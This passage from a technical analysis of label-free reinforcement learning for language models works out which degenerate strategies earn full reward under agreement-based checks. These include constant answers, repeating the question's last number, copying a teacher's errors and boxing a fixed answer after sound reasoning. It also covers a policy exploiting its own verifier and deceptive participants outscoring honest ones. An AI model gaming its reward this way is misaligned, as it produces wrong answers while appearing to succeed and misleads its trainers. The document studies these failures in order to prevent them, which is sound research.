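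Joint training added another 1.6 points, probably because the smaller model's labels improved as it learned. Its own average rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. The comparison is small and covers only a weaker teacher from the same family. A fixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct might come closer to the 58.2% that the same model achieved as a jointly trained peer, and it could not collapse to a constant answer along with the policy.

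## Which degenerate answers still earn full reward after decoupling?

A fixed peer never corrects its own mistakes, so a policy can earn full reward by learning them. Whether a degenerate strategy pays therefore depends on the check as well as on the strategy. The table below compares five strategies:

- a constant answer, such as 0 to every question
- an answer set only by the question's format, such as 1/2 whenever a question asks for a probability
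- a shortcut that survives rewording, such as repeating the last number in the question
- a shared error, such as 13 for the primes question when the check also gives 13
- sound reasoning followed by a fixed boxed answer, such as a correct derivation of 142 and then a boxed 0

In each cell, the first word shows whether the strategy earns full reward when only the policy adopts it (the solo test), and the second shows whether the policy and the check can both settle on it at full reward (the joint test). The entries apply to rewrites that keep the question's format and last number. A shared error counts only on questions where both the policy and the check make it.

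| Strategy | Same-question vote | Reworded question | Frozen teacher | Slowly updated teacher | Jointly trained peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | no / yes | no / yes |
| Answer set by format | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | no / yes | no / yes |
| Repeating the last number | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | no / yes | no / yes |
| Shared error | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
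| Sound reasoning, fixed box | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | no / yes | no / yes |

Shared errors earn reward in every setup because the labels already contain them. The other four strategies earn reward only if the labels change to match them. The labels change immediately when the policy supplies them, can change over time when the check is still learning, and cannot change when they come from a frozen teacher.

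A frozen teacher still cannot revive a policy that has already collapsed completely, any more than a slowly updated one can.

A response that reasons soundly and then boxes 0 gets the same reward as a constant answer, because the reward depends only on the boxed answer. The drift penalty is too weak to discourage either.

### Constants survive any rewording

Suppose a policy always gives the same answer f(x) to a question x. When labels cross between x and its rewrite x′, the rollouts on both versions earn 1 if f(x) = f(x′) and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore

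R(f) = share of pairs in which f(x) = f(x′)

The reward equals 1 exactly when the policy gives the same answer to both wordings in every pair. A policy that gives the same answer to every question always meets this condition. Adding more rewrites doesn't change this, since a policy that always answers 0 will answer 0 to ten wordings of a question as well as to two.

The same proof covers any answer the policy computes from a feature that rewriting leaves unchanged. A faithful rewrite preserves the correct answer, but it may also preserve the last number in the question, and the policy earns the same reward for giving either one.

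Yang and colleagues print two questions from their training data alongside DeepSeek-R1's rewrites, and each rewrite keeps the last number of the original. A policy that always repeats the last number would therefore earn full reward on both pairs. One question asks for the shortest angle bisector in a triangle with sides of 14, 14 and 26, and the rewrite turns the triangle into a park with the same measurements. The policy would answer 26 both times, but the correct answer is 3√3. Both versions also ask for the answer "in simplest radical form", so a policy that gives √2 to every such request would earn full reward too. The other question asks how many vertical asymptotes the graph of 2/(x² + x − 6) has. The last number is 6 in both versions, but the correct answer is 2.

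Two pairs are too few to show how common this is, and the shortcut fails when rewording changes the last number. That number is 40 in the primes question but 39 in its lockers version, so repeating it earns no reward. If the last number stayed the same in 80% of pairs, the shortcut would earn an average reward of 0.80. Zhang and colleagues told their rewriter not to copy phrases or sentence structures, but their instructions don't mention the order of the numbers.

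Bad rewrites give constant answers a further advantage. If a rewrite changes the correct answer, a policy that solves both versions correctly gets no reward for that pair, while a constant answer still gets full reward. In the test by Wang and colleagues, two strong models gave matching answers to only about 89% of question pairs. A policy that answered as they did would earn about 0.89, while one that always answered 0 would earn 1.00.

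### A frozen teacher rewards imitation

When the labels are a frozen teacher's stored answers, the average reward is the share of questions on which the policy gives the teacher's answer. Suppose the teacher labels 100 questions and gets 60 right. It answers 0 on two questions, and 0 is the correct answer to only one of the 100.

| What the policy answers | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to every question | 0.02 | 1% |
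| The correct answer to every question | 0.60 | 100% |
| The teacher's answer to every question | 1.00 | 60% |

Decoupling with a frozen teacher prevents collapse to a constant answer, which now earns almost no reward, but it rewards the policy for copying the teacher's errors. A policy that could solve all 100 questions would have to replace 40 correct answers with the teacher's wrong ones to earn full reward.

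The policy does not always learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher's label is 13 and all eight rollouts correctly answer 12, every reward is 0 and the policy keeps its correct answer. If even one rollout answers 13, training starts to push the policy towards that answer. A policy can therefore stay more accurate than its teacher on questions where it almost never makes the teacher's mistake.

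Full reward also requires the labels to stay the same. If the teacher votes afresh each time and its majority is 13 in 70% of votes and 12 in the other 30%, the policy does best by always answering 13, which earns an average reward of 0.70. Answering 13 and 12 in the same proportions as the teacher would earn only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average.

How little a constant earns depends on the type of question. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a constant earns about 0.25 if the teacher uses all the letters equally often. A policy that adapts its answer to the format can do better still:

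R = Σ over formats k of (share of questions in k) × (frequency of the most common label in k)

Suppose that 80 of the 100 questions ask for a number and 20 are true-or-false. Suppose also that the teacher's most common number is 2, which it gives on four questions, and that it answers "true" on 12. Always answering 2 then earns 0.04, and always answering "true" earns 0.12. Answering 2 to every number question and "true" to every true-or-false question earns 0.16. That is still far from full reward, but ignoring the content could earn much more on a training set made up mostly of true-or-false questions.

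### When the check can change too

With a slowly updated teacher or a jointly trained peer, always answering 0 earns more reward than always answering correctly only once the teacher or peer answers 0 more often than it answers correctly.

If both sides answer 0 to everything, however, they are at a joint fixed point, where the rewards no longer change either model. For a slowly updated teacher whose weights have caught up with the policy's weights w, the update gives

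α · w + (1 − α) · w = w

so the teacher stays where it is as well. In Co-rewarding-II, even the drift penalty is zero at this point, because it measures the policy's distance from the teacher.

This state is also stable, because any rollout that departs from the shared 0 loses its reward and becomes less likely.

Yang and colleagues derived equations for how the probability of the correct answer changes in paired models. The derivation doesn't depend on the answer being correct, so the equations also show how a constant answer such as 0 could spread from one model to the other. Suppose both models answer a question with either 0 or 12. If their probabilities of answering 0 add up to more than 1, both models move towards always answering 0. This would happen if a collapsed model answered 0 in 99% of its rollouts and a healthy one answered 12 in 98%, because 0.99 + 0.02 is 1.01. If the collapsed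 model answered 0 in only 97%, the sum would be 0.99 and both models would move towards 12. The result is an average tendency under the theorem's simplifying assumptions, but it suggests that a peer becomes a poor safeguard once a collapse is far advanced, even though it is a good one early on.

Adding more peers to the chain doesn't remove the fixed point either. Yang and colleagues also trained three models in a ring, where each model's majority answers score the next model. If all three always answer 0, they all earn full reward, though all three now have to adopt that constant.

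### Which of these outcomes have appeared in language models?

The proofs show which states earn full reward, but training may never reach them. Only constant answers under same-question voting have clearly appeared in training. The collapsed responses that Shafayat and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues published all end in a fixed 0 or 1, in several cases after sound reasoning. The format rule and the last-number rule follow from the algebra, but none of the published responses is an example of either.

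The DAPO-14k collapse with reworded questions may be another case of a constant answer, but the evidence doesn't settle it.

Training was stable in the experiments with frozen teachers, but we can't tell from test scores alone how many of the teacher's errors the policy copied. Yang and colleagues' 7B model ended up far more accurate than the fixed 3B model that labelled its training questions, so it evidently had not become a copy of its teacher. This fits the observation that training can leave a confident correct answer unchanged.

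No shared constant appeared in the published runs with slowly updated teachers or jointly trained peers. In Yang and colleagues' ring experiments, all five reported models improved over their untrained versions, including Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, which collapsed when it trained alone by majority voting. These runs show that training can avoid the shared constant for a few hundred steps.

### Co-training theory had to exclude constants

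Researchers faced the same problem long before language models. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) studied two classifiers that see different parts of the same example and produce labels for each other. The classifiers identified web pages for university courses, one from the words on the page and the other from the words in links pointing to it.

The co-training experiment started with 12 labelled pages and 776 unlabelled ones. Co-training reduced the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%, while calling every page negative would have given an error of 22%. The procedure also made it hard for the classifiers to drift towards calling every page negative, because in every round each one had to label one page as positive and three as negative, roughly the proportions in the data.

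The theory assumes that an example's two parts, the page text and the link text, are independent once its true class is known. If any positive page text can occur with any positive link text, and likewise for negatives, then classifiers that agree perfectly must give the same label to every example within a true class. That allows only four labellings: the correct one, the reversed one, and two constant ones, all positive and all negative.

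Blum and Mitchell's theorem gets past the constants by requiring a classifier h that is already slightly useful. For some margin ε above zero, it must satisfy

P(h = positive) ≥ ε

P(truly positive | h = positive) ≥ P(truly positive) + ε

A classifier that always answers "negative" fails the first condition, and one that always answers "positive" fails the second because its answer carries no information about the page. Unlabelled examples are enough to reach high accuracy given a slightly useful classifier and a class of rules that can be learned from noisy labels.

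Agreement constrains a language model much less than it constrains co-training. In co-training, the same words recur on many pages and link the pages into two groups. A rewritten question is linked only to its original, so 50 question pairs form 50 separate groups. With 1,000 possible answers for each group, there are 1000^50 ways to agree perfectly, compared with four in the co-training case. A language model's shared weights do connect the questions, but that connection can lead the model to give the same wrong answer to different questions.

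Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turned agreement into a limit on error. Take all the examples to which the second classifier gives a particular label, and let d be the share on which the first classifier disagrees. If d is below one half for every label and the sample is very large, the first classifier's error on the corresponding true class is at most

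d / (1 − 2d)

Disagreement of 10% therefore limits the error to 12.5%, and disagreement of 25% limits it to 50%. The condition has to hold for every label, which rules out constant classifiers. Two classifiers that always answer 0 never disagree, but they never assign any other label, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

Even with varied labels, agreement can identify the classes only up to a change of names. Two classifiers that both swap "positive" and "negative" agree as often as two correct ones, so Dasgupta and colleagues use a few labelled examples to decide which name belongs to which class.

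The bound doesn't carry over to current language models. Two peers trained on similar text make related mistakes, which breaks the independence assumption. The sampling error in the full bound also grows with the number of bits needed to write down the two classifiers. Taken literally, the bound would require more than 300 billion examples of every label for two models with 7 billion 16-bit weights each.

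Later theorists replaced independence with a weaker condition on how unlabelled examples connect, but they had to make stronger assumptions about the learners. Other researchers dropped the separate views and trained different learners on the same input, which is closer to pairing a Qwen model with a Llama model.

### Why image models can avoid constant outputs

Self-supervised vision is a more encouraging precedent. Its methods train a network, without labels, to turn an image into a list of numbers called its representation. Many make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to give both copies similar representations. A network can do this perfectly by giving every image the same representation.

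*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a method whose objective keeps this flaw. One network processes the first copy of the image, and a slowly updated copy of that network produces the target from the second copy of the image. A small additional network, the predictor, is trained to predict the target from the first network's representation. Giving every image the same representation is still optimal under this objective, but training did not converge to that solution. BYOL's representations gave 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark.

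The proposed explanation is that the target network's weights follow the first network's, and these updates are not designed to reduce the difference between the two networks' outputs. So there is no general reason for the pair to end up where that difference is smallest.

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that the slow copy is not essential. Its method, SimSiam, uses the same network on both sides but treats the target as fixed when calculating each update (a stop-gradient). Accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient. Without it, the outputs became constant, the loss reached its minimum, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%, even with the stop-gradient.

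That result matters for language models, because label-free reinforcement learning already treats the label as fixed during each update and has no predictor. A simple version of self-agreement shows why treating the label as fixed doesn't help. Suppose each rollout earns 1 if it matches one other rollout from the same policy. The average reward and its gradient are

R = Σ over a of π(a | x)²

∇R = 2 · Σ over a of π(a | x) · ∇π(a | x)

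If training treats the other rollout as fixed, the factor of 2 disappears and nothing else changes, so the policy takes a smaller step in the same direction. Chen and He make the equivalent point about their symmetric loss, where the stop-gradient only halves the update if there is no predictor.

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explain the predictor's role with linear networks. In the simplest case, an image is a single number with variance 1, and each altered copy adds independent noise with variance σ². The first network multiplies its copy by w, the target network multiplies the other by v, and the predictor multiplies the first network's output by p. Ignoring a small term that shrinks all weights, their equations reduce to

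dw/dt = p · [v − p(1 + σ²)w]

If w reaches 0, every image gets the same output. The table shows what happens for σ² = 0.25, where p = 1 means there is no predictor.

| Target | Predictor | What happens to w |
|---|---|---|
| Same network (v = w) | none (p = 1) | shrinks to 0 at a rate of 0.25 |
| Slowly updated copy | none (p = 1) | shrinks to 0 about ten times as slowly |
| Frozen copy | none (p = 1) | settles at 0.8 times v |
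| Same network (v = w) | p = 0.5 | grows at a rate of 0.19 |

The second row uses the update speed from Tian and colleagues' experiments. In this model, a frozen target prevents collapse, but a slowly updated copy only delays it. With the predictor, w grows instead of shrinking. As the predictor learns, p rises towards 0.8, where w stops growing at a value above zero. The constant output is still a resting point, but training now moves away from it.

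The experiments by Grill and colleagues agree with the table. A fixed network with random weights gave only 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but a network trained to predict its outputs reached 18.8%. The fixed target prevented collapse, though the trained network remained far below the full method. A moving-average teacher without labels or a predictor collapsed.

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) extends the analysis to classifiers, using a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits by matching representations of images and labels. The distance between representations kept shrinking towards zero under ordinary training, but with a stop-gradient and a shared projection network it levelled off above zero and training accuracy stayed high.

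Zhang and colleagues cite BYOL as an inspiration for Co-rewarding-II, and their schedule for α has the same cosine shape as BYOL's. But Co-rewarding-II compares the policy's answers directly with the teacher's and has no predictor, so the vision method it most resembles is the moving-average teacher that collapsed. This resemblance suggests that Co-rewarding-II could collapse too, but doesn't show that it will. An image network without a predictor keeps losing information until its outputs are constant, whereas a language model may settle on its answers before a constant answer spreads.

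## Can the check be changed so that constant answers stop paying?

Constant answers were a known problem long before anyone trained language models by rewarding agreement. They came up in peer prediction, the theory of how to pay people for reports that nobody can verify, such as image labels or the grades students give each other's essays. The organiser bases each person's payment on how their report compares with someone else's. The simplest rule pays two people whenever their reports match, which is the same rule as the agreement reward.

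Two graders who give every essay three points out of five always match, even without reading anything. Theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium* because the reports don't depend on what the graders saw and neither grader can earn more by changing alone. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 result by Jurca and Faltings about two people who answer a single yes-or-no question. If a payment rule uses only their two reports and makes honesty an equilibrium, it also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. A better rule therefore needs more than one question.

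### Subtracting agreement across questions

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a rule that removes the reward for constant answers when questions have two possible answers. As Shnayder and colleagues explain it, the organiser secretly picks one question as the bonus and two others as the penalty. Two people earn 1 if they agree on the bonus question, and lose 1 if the first person's answer to one penalty question matches the second person's answer to the other. Graders who always give three points match both times, so they earn 1, lose 1 and finish with zero.

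Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, write the average payment over N questions as

R = (1/N) · Σ over i of 1[a_i = b_i] − 1/(N(N−1)) · Σ over i ≠ j of 1[a_i = b_j]

Here a_i and b_i are the two sides' answers to question i, and 1[...] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to 100 questions, 80 with numeric answers and 20 true-or-false. It assumes honest answers agree 80% of the time on the same question and 5% of the time on different ones.

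| What both sides answer | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to every question | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 to number questions, "true" to the rest | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Their honest answers | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| The last number in the question | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A constant answer gets zero reward even if only one side adopts it. If a frozen teacher answers 0 on two questions in 100, a policy that always answers 0 matches it 2% of the time on the same question and 2% of the time across questions, so the two terms cancel. Sound reasoning followed by a boxed 0 also gets zero. The format rule still gets 0.32, but that falls to zero if the second term compares only questions of the same format.

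The penalty hardly affects a policy that repeats the last number, because those numbers vary about as much as honest answers do. This shortcut gets a higher reward than honest answering, since the two sides always agree. The penalty also doesn't eliminate shared errors, such as 13 for the primes question. Shnayder and colleagues describe the same weakness in people, who could grade essays by their length or label images by the colour of the top-left pixel. Honest answers are sure to get the highest reward only if they produce more agreement beyond chance than any such shortcut, which is hard to achieve on questions the policy often gets wrong.

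The original guarantee also assumes that answers behave like distinct categories. If one side arrives at 12, every other answer must become less likely than usual on the other side. The primes question breaks this condition. Its common mistake is 13, so a 12 on one side makes a 13 on the other more likely than usual. Both sides could then get more reward by answering 13 whenever they arrive at 12 or 13. When Shnayder and colleagues tested the condition on 104 peer-grading questions from online courses, it held for about a third of those with three possible grades and for none with more.

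Their own rule, Correlated Agreement, rewards any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance, so changing a 12 to a 13 gains nothing, and constant answers still earn zero. But if the organiser has to learn from the reports which pairs qualify, the guarantee needs a number of questions that grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, and the cube of that is a billion. The rule is better suited to tasks with few categories. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) adapts it to federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data.

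### The penalty inside GRPO

GRPO needs a score for each rollout rather than for a whole set of answers. A natural translation is

r_i = m_i − c · f(a_i)

where m_i is the usual reward for matching the label, and f(a_i) is the share of the other questions in the batch whose label equals the rollout's answer. The weight c is 1 in peer prediction.

This penalty works while a constant answer is still spreading. Suppose the label for the primes question is 12, and 0 is already the label on 30% of the other questions. Two of the eight rollouts answer 12, three answer 13 and three answer 0. Without the penalty, the 13s and the 0s all get an advantage of −0.58. With it, the 13s get −0.27 and the 0s get −0.85, so training discourages the spreading answer most.

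The penalty stops working later in training. Suppose 0 has become the label on the primes question and on 90% of the others, and seven rollouts answer 0 while one answers 12. Each 0 now gets a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the 12 gets 0. The penalty cuts the gap between them to a tenth, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. The advantages are therefore +0.38 and −2.65, the same as without the penalty. With c = 1, a rollout that matches the label can never get a lower reward than one that doesn't. The algorithm in the SRT run skips the division, so the penalty would at least make its push toward 0 ten times weaker. If all eight rollouts answer 0, neither algorithm produces an update.

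A larger weight could reverse the push toward the constant answer. With c = 2, each 0 in the second example gets a reward of −0.8, and the lone 12 gets an advantage of +2.65. But a larger weight can also penalize correct answers that are common. In a batch of true-or-false questions where "true" is the label 80% of the time, a correct "true" would get a reward of −0.6 and an incorrect "false" would get −0.4.

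The number of different answers in a batch is useful because a trainer can count them without labels. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked this number while training on MATH. It dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the policy gave the same final answer across entire batches.

Ye and colleagues change the training update but not the check. The reward is the share of the group that gave the same answer, plus a bonus for a readable format, but it is used to train only the reasoning and formatting, not the tokens inside the box. This targets the policy that correctly derives 142 and then boxes 0. Training stayed stable on three models, and average scores on nine benchmarks were 0.3 to 2.6 points above majority voting, even though they used the best checkpoint for any baseline that collapsed late. However, a constant answer still earns full reward, and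 the policy could learn to end its reasoning with "so the answer is 0", since those words lie outside the box.

*RESTRAIN* (2025) penalises low-confidence rollouts and gives less weight to questions on which the policy's answers vary, but it doesn't penalise repetition either. Training was more stable than with majority voting. However, a collapsed policy gives the same answer in every rollout with high confidence, so these penalties would hardly affect it.

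### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied another form of peer prediction to whole responses, including the reasoning. A separate model, the expert, predicts one participant's response (the target) with and without seeing another participant's response (the source). The source earns

score = log P(target | source) − log P(target)

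where P is the probability that the expert assigns. A response scores well if it helps the expert predict what another model wrote. The second term does the work of the cross-question penalty: if the expert already knows that the target will be 0, another 0 doesn't help.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same beliefs about how likely different answers are, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. A second theorem relaxes this condition for large groups of participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population, but honesty is then only approximately optimal.

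The reward for constant answers depends heavily on what the expert has learned. An expert that never learns from the batch might give 0 a probability of 1% at first and 50% after seeing another model answer 0. A constant answer of 0 would then get a reward of ln 50, or about 3.9. The method includes a score that could train the expert to predict better, but Qiu and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments.

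The main training experiment began by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring responses. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, the experiment is weak evidence about reward collapse because the pairs were fixed in advance, so the policy could not adapt to the scoring as it would in reinforcement learning.

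The scores were also unreliable for single questions. When one copy of a model answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. The scores were more reliable with a much smaller expert. The theorems don't rule out deception by several participants at once, which is the closest parallel to two models drifting towards the same constant. The method is also slow, taking 20 to 80 GPU hours for one evaluation on 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

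### Questions whose answers must change

Constant answers pass a check that rewords the question because rewording doesn't change the correct answer. A check could instead change the question in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this idea for yes-or-no questions in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They completed each question once with "yes" and once with "no", then trained a small classifier on the language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that each version was true. The two probabilities had to add up to 1, and one had to be close to 0. A classifier that calls everything true fails this test. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a classifier can pass it perfectly by detecting any yes-or-no feature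 of the question. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the classifier often detected the word instead of the answer.

The same strengths and weaknesses appear with numerical answers. Suppose the alteration should change a correct answer a into T(a), and the policy gets a reward of 1 if its answer to the altered question equals T applied to its answer to the original. A policy that always answers c passes only if T(c) = c. In the question about Sam's missed days, doubling both the 20 days and the $660 doubles the answer from 6 to 12. The table compares this with other alterations.

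| Alteration | Correct answer | Constants that still pay | Does repeating the last number pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | stays the same | all | yes, if the number stays |
| Double the days and the total | doubles | 0 | yes |
| Ask for the probability that an event does *not* happen | p becomes 1 − p | 1/2 | no |
| End with "give the answer plus 7" | rises by 7 | none | no |

Doubling the answer is a poor choice because 0 doubled is still 0, and several collapsed policies gave 0 as their constant answer. Asking for the probability of the opposite event still passes a rule that answers 1/2 to every probability question. Adding 7 changes every constant, so the check rejects both of these, and it also rejects a fixed boxed answer that follows sound reasoning.

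A policy could still answer 0 to every original question and 7 to every altered one by reading only the final instruction. Varying the added number doesn't help, since the policy can repeat that number. The cross-question penalty would penalize this policy if the trainer applied it to the original questions, which all get the same answer. Neither change removes errors that affect both answers. For example, a policy that counts 1 as a prime answers 13 to the original question and 20 to the altered one, and these pass the check because they differ by 7.

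Altered questions need as many extra rollouts as reworded ones, and the trainer has to know how each alteration changes the answer. Asking for 7 to be added to the answer works for any question with a numerical answer, but the effect of other alterations can be harder to predict. For example, doubling the limit in the primes question raises the answer from 12 to 22 rather than doubling it to 24.

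### Recovering the question from the answer

He and colleagues describe DuPO, a 2025 method by She and colleagues that uses a different kind of check. The model has to recover the original input from its own output, and it is rewarded according to how well it does so. For Sam's question, a trainer could hide the $660 and ask the model to work it out from the remaining numbers and the proposed answer. An answer of 6 missed days gives 14 × 60 − 6 × 30 = 660, which earns the reward. An answer of 0 gives 20 × 60 = 1,200, which doesn't. He and colleagues class this reward as external because the original text provides the reference and training can't change it.

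A constant answer contains no information about the hidden number, so it gets only the reward a guess would. The same is true of an answer that depends only on the question's format. It is also true of a fixed boxed answer that follows sound reasoning, as long as the model doesn't see that reasoning when it tries to recover the number.

Repeating the last number always works if that is the number the trainer hides. The policy answers 660, and the model copies it back. If the trainer instead chose the hidden number at random after the policy had answered, the trick would work only about a quarter of the time on Sam's question, which contains four numbers. Errors can also survive the check if the model makes the same mistake in both directions.

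Some correct answers would also go unrewarded. There are 12 primes below 38, 39, 40 and 41, so the answer 12 isn't enough to recover the original limit of 40. A trainer would have to restrict the check to questions that can be reversed and run a second calculation on every rollout.

### When checking is easier than solving

Some tasks don't need agreement because each answer can be checked on its own. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, one solution is 4 × 25 − 6. A single calculation confirms it, although finding it takes some searching. No single expression solves every puzzle. He and colleagues list other tasks that can be checked this way, such as writing code that passes tests and proving theorems in the proof-checking language Lean.

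Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, with each model judging its own solutions as correct or incorrect. Both became more accurate than when they were rewarded for low uncertainty. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards fell as the policy began to exploit the verifier, but then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

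Self-verification is still unsafe despite the encouraging recovery. If the current policy is also the verifier, it can get full reward by approving everything, so it fails the solo test. A short program could check the same arithmetic without this weakness. But for most of the competition problems discussed so far, the final answer is just a number, and checking it means solving the problem again.

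### Buying a few true labels

A more general solution is to obtain correct answers for some questions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested how much harm wrong majority votes do. They trained three Qwen3 models on the DAPO problems by majority voting. In a second set of runs, they used the answer key to give zero weight to every question whose majority answer was wrong. Training with ordinary voting improved at first and then collapsed, while training without the wrong votes stayed stable.

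Wang and colleagues conclude that wrong votes are the main cause of collapse, although Shafayat and colleagues' run on stored votes stayed stable even though many of those votes were wrong. Once the wrong votes are removed, an answer of 0 that spreads across questions gets no reward where it is wrong. But removing them requires knowing the correct answer to every question, so this isn't a practical method.

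Their practical version, CARE, buys true labels for 20% of the questions in each batch. It aims for the questions where a true label would change the update most, as measured by

d = ‖A − Â‖

where A and Â are the lists of advantages under the true label and the majority label. For eight rollouts, d can be at most 5.66. It reaches this maximum when seven rollouts answer 0 and one correctly answers 12, because the true label reverses every advantage. If all eight answer 0 and the correct answer is 12, both lists contain only zeros and d is 0. Buying the label would then change nothing.

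Computing d requires the true label, so CARE has to predict d instead. A small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the model's internal activations, response lengths and the spread of answers. For the two larger models, CARE keeps the majority label on the 25% of questions where it seems most reliable. A second classifier picks another 20% of the questions to buy labels for, and CARE drops the remaining 55%. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

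| Model | Majority voting | True labels for a random 20% | CARE, 20% | Full answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Buying true labels for randomly chosen questions brought almost no benefit, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a policy agrees with its own majority answer 80% of the time and is correct 60% of the time. If true labels cover 20% of the questions and majority votes cover the rest, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76. Always answering 0 would earn about 0.80, which is still higher. If the trainer instead keeps majority labels on only 25% of the questions, buys true labels for 20% and drops the rest, the same policy averages 0.71 and the constant answer averages 0.56.

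The experiments support this. Random selection did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the true labels than when they also kept the majority votes. CARE did better than most of these label-only runs, so reliable votes still help. At a 20% share of true labels, CARE needs about 3,500 of them for each pass through the DAPO problems. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 40% share was enough to match training with the full answer key.
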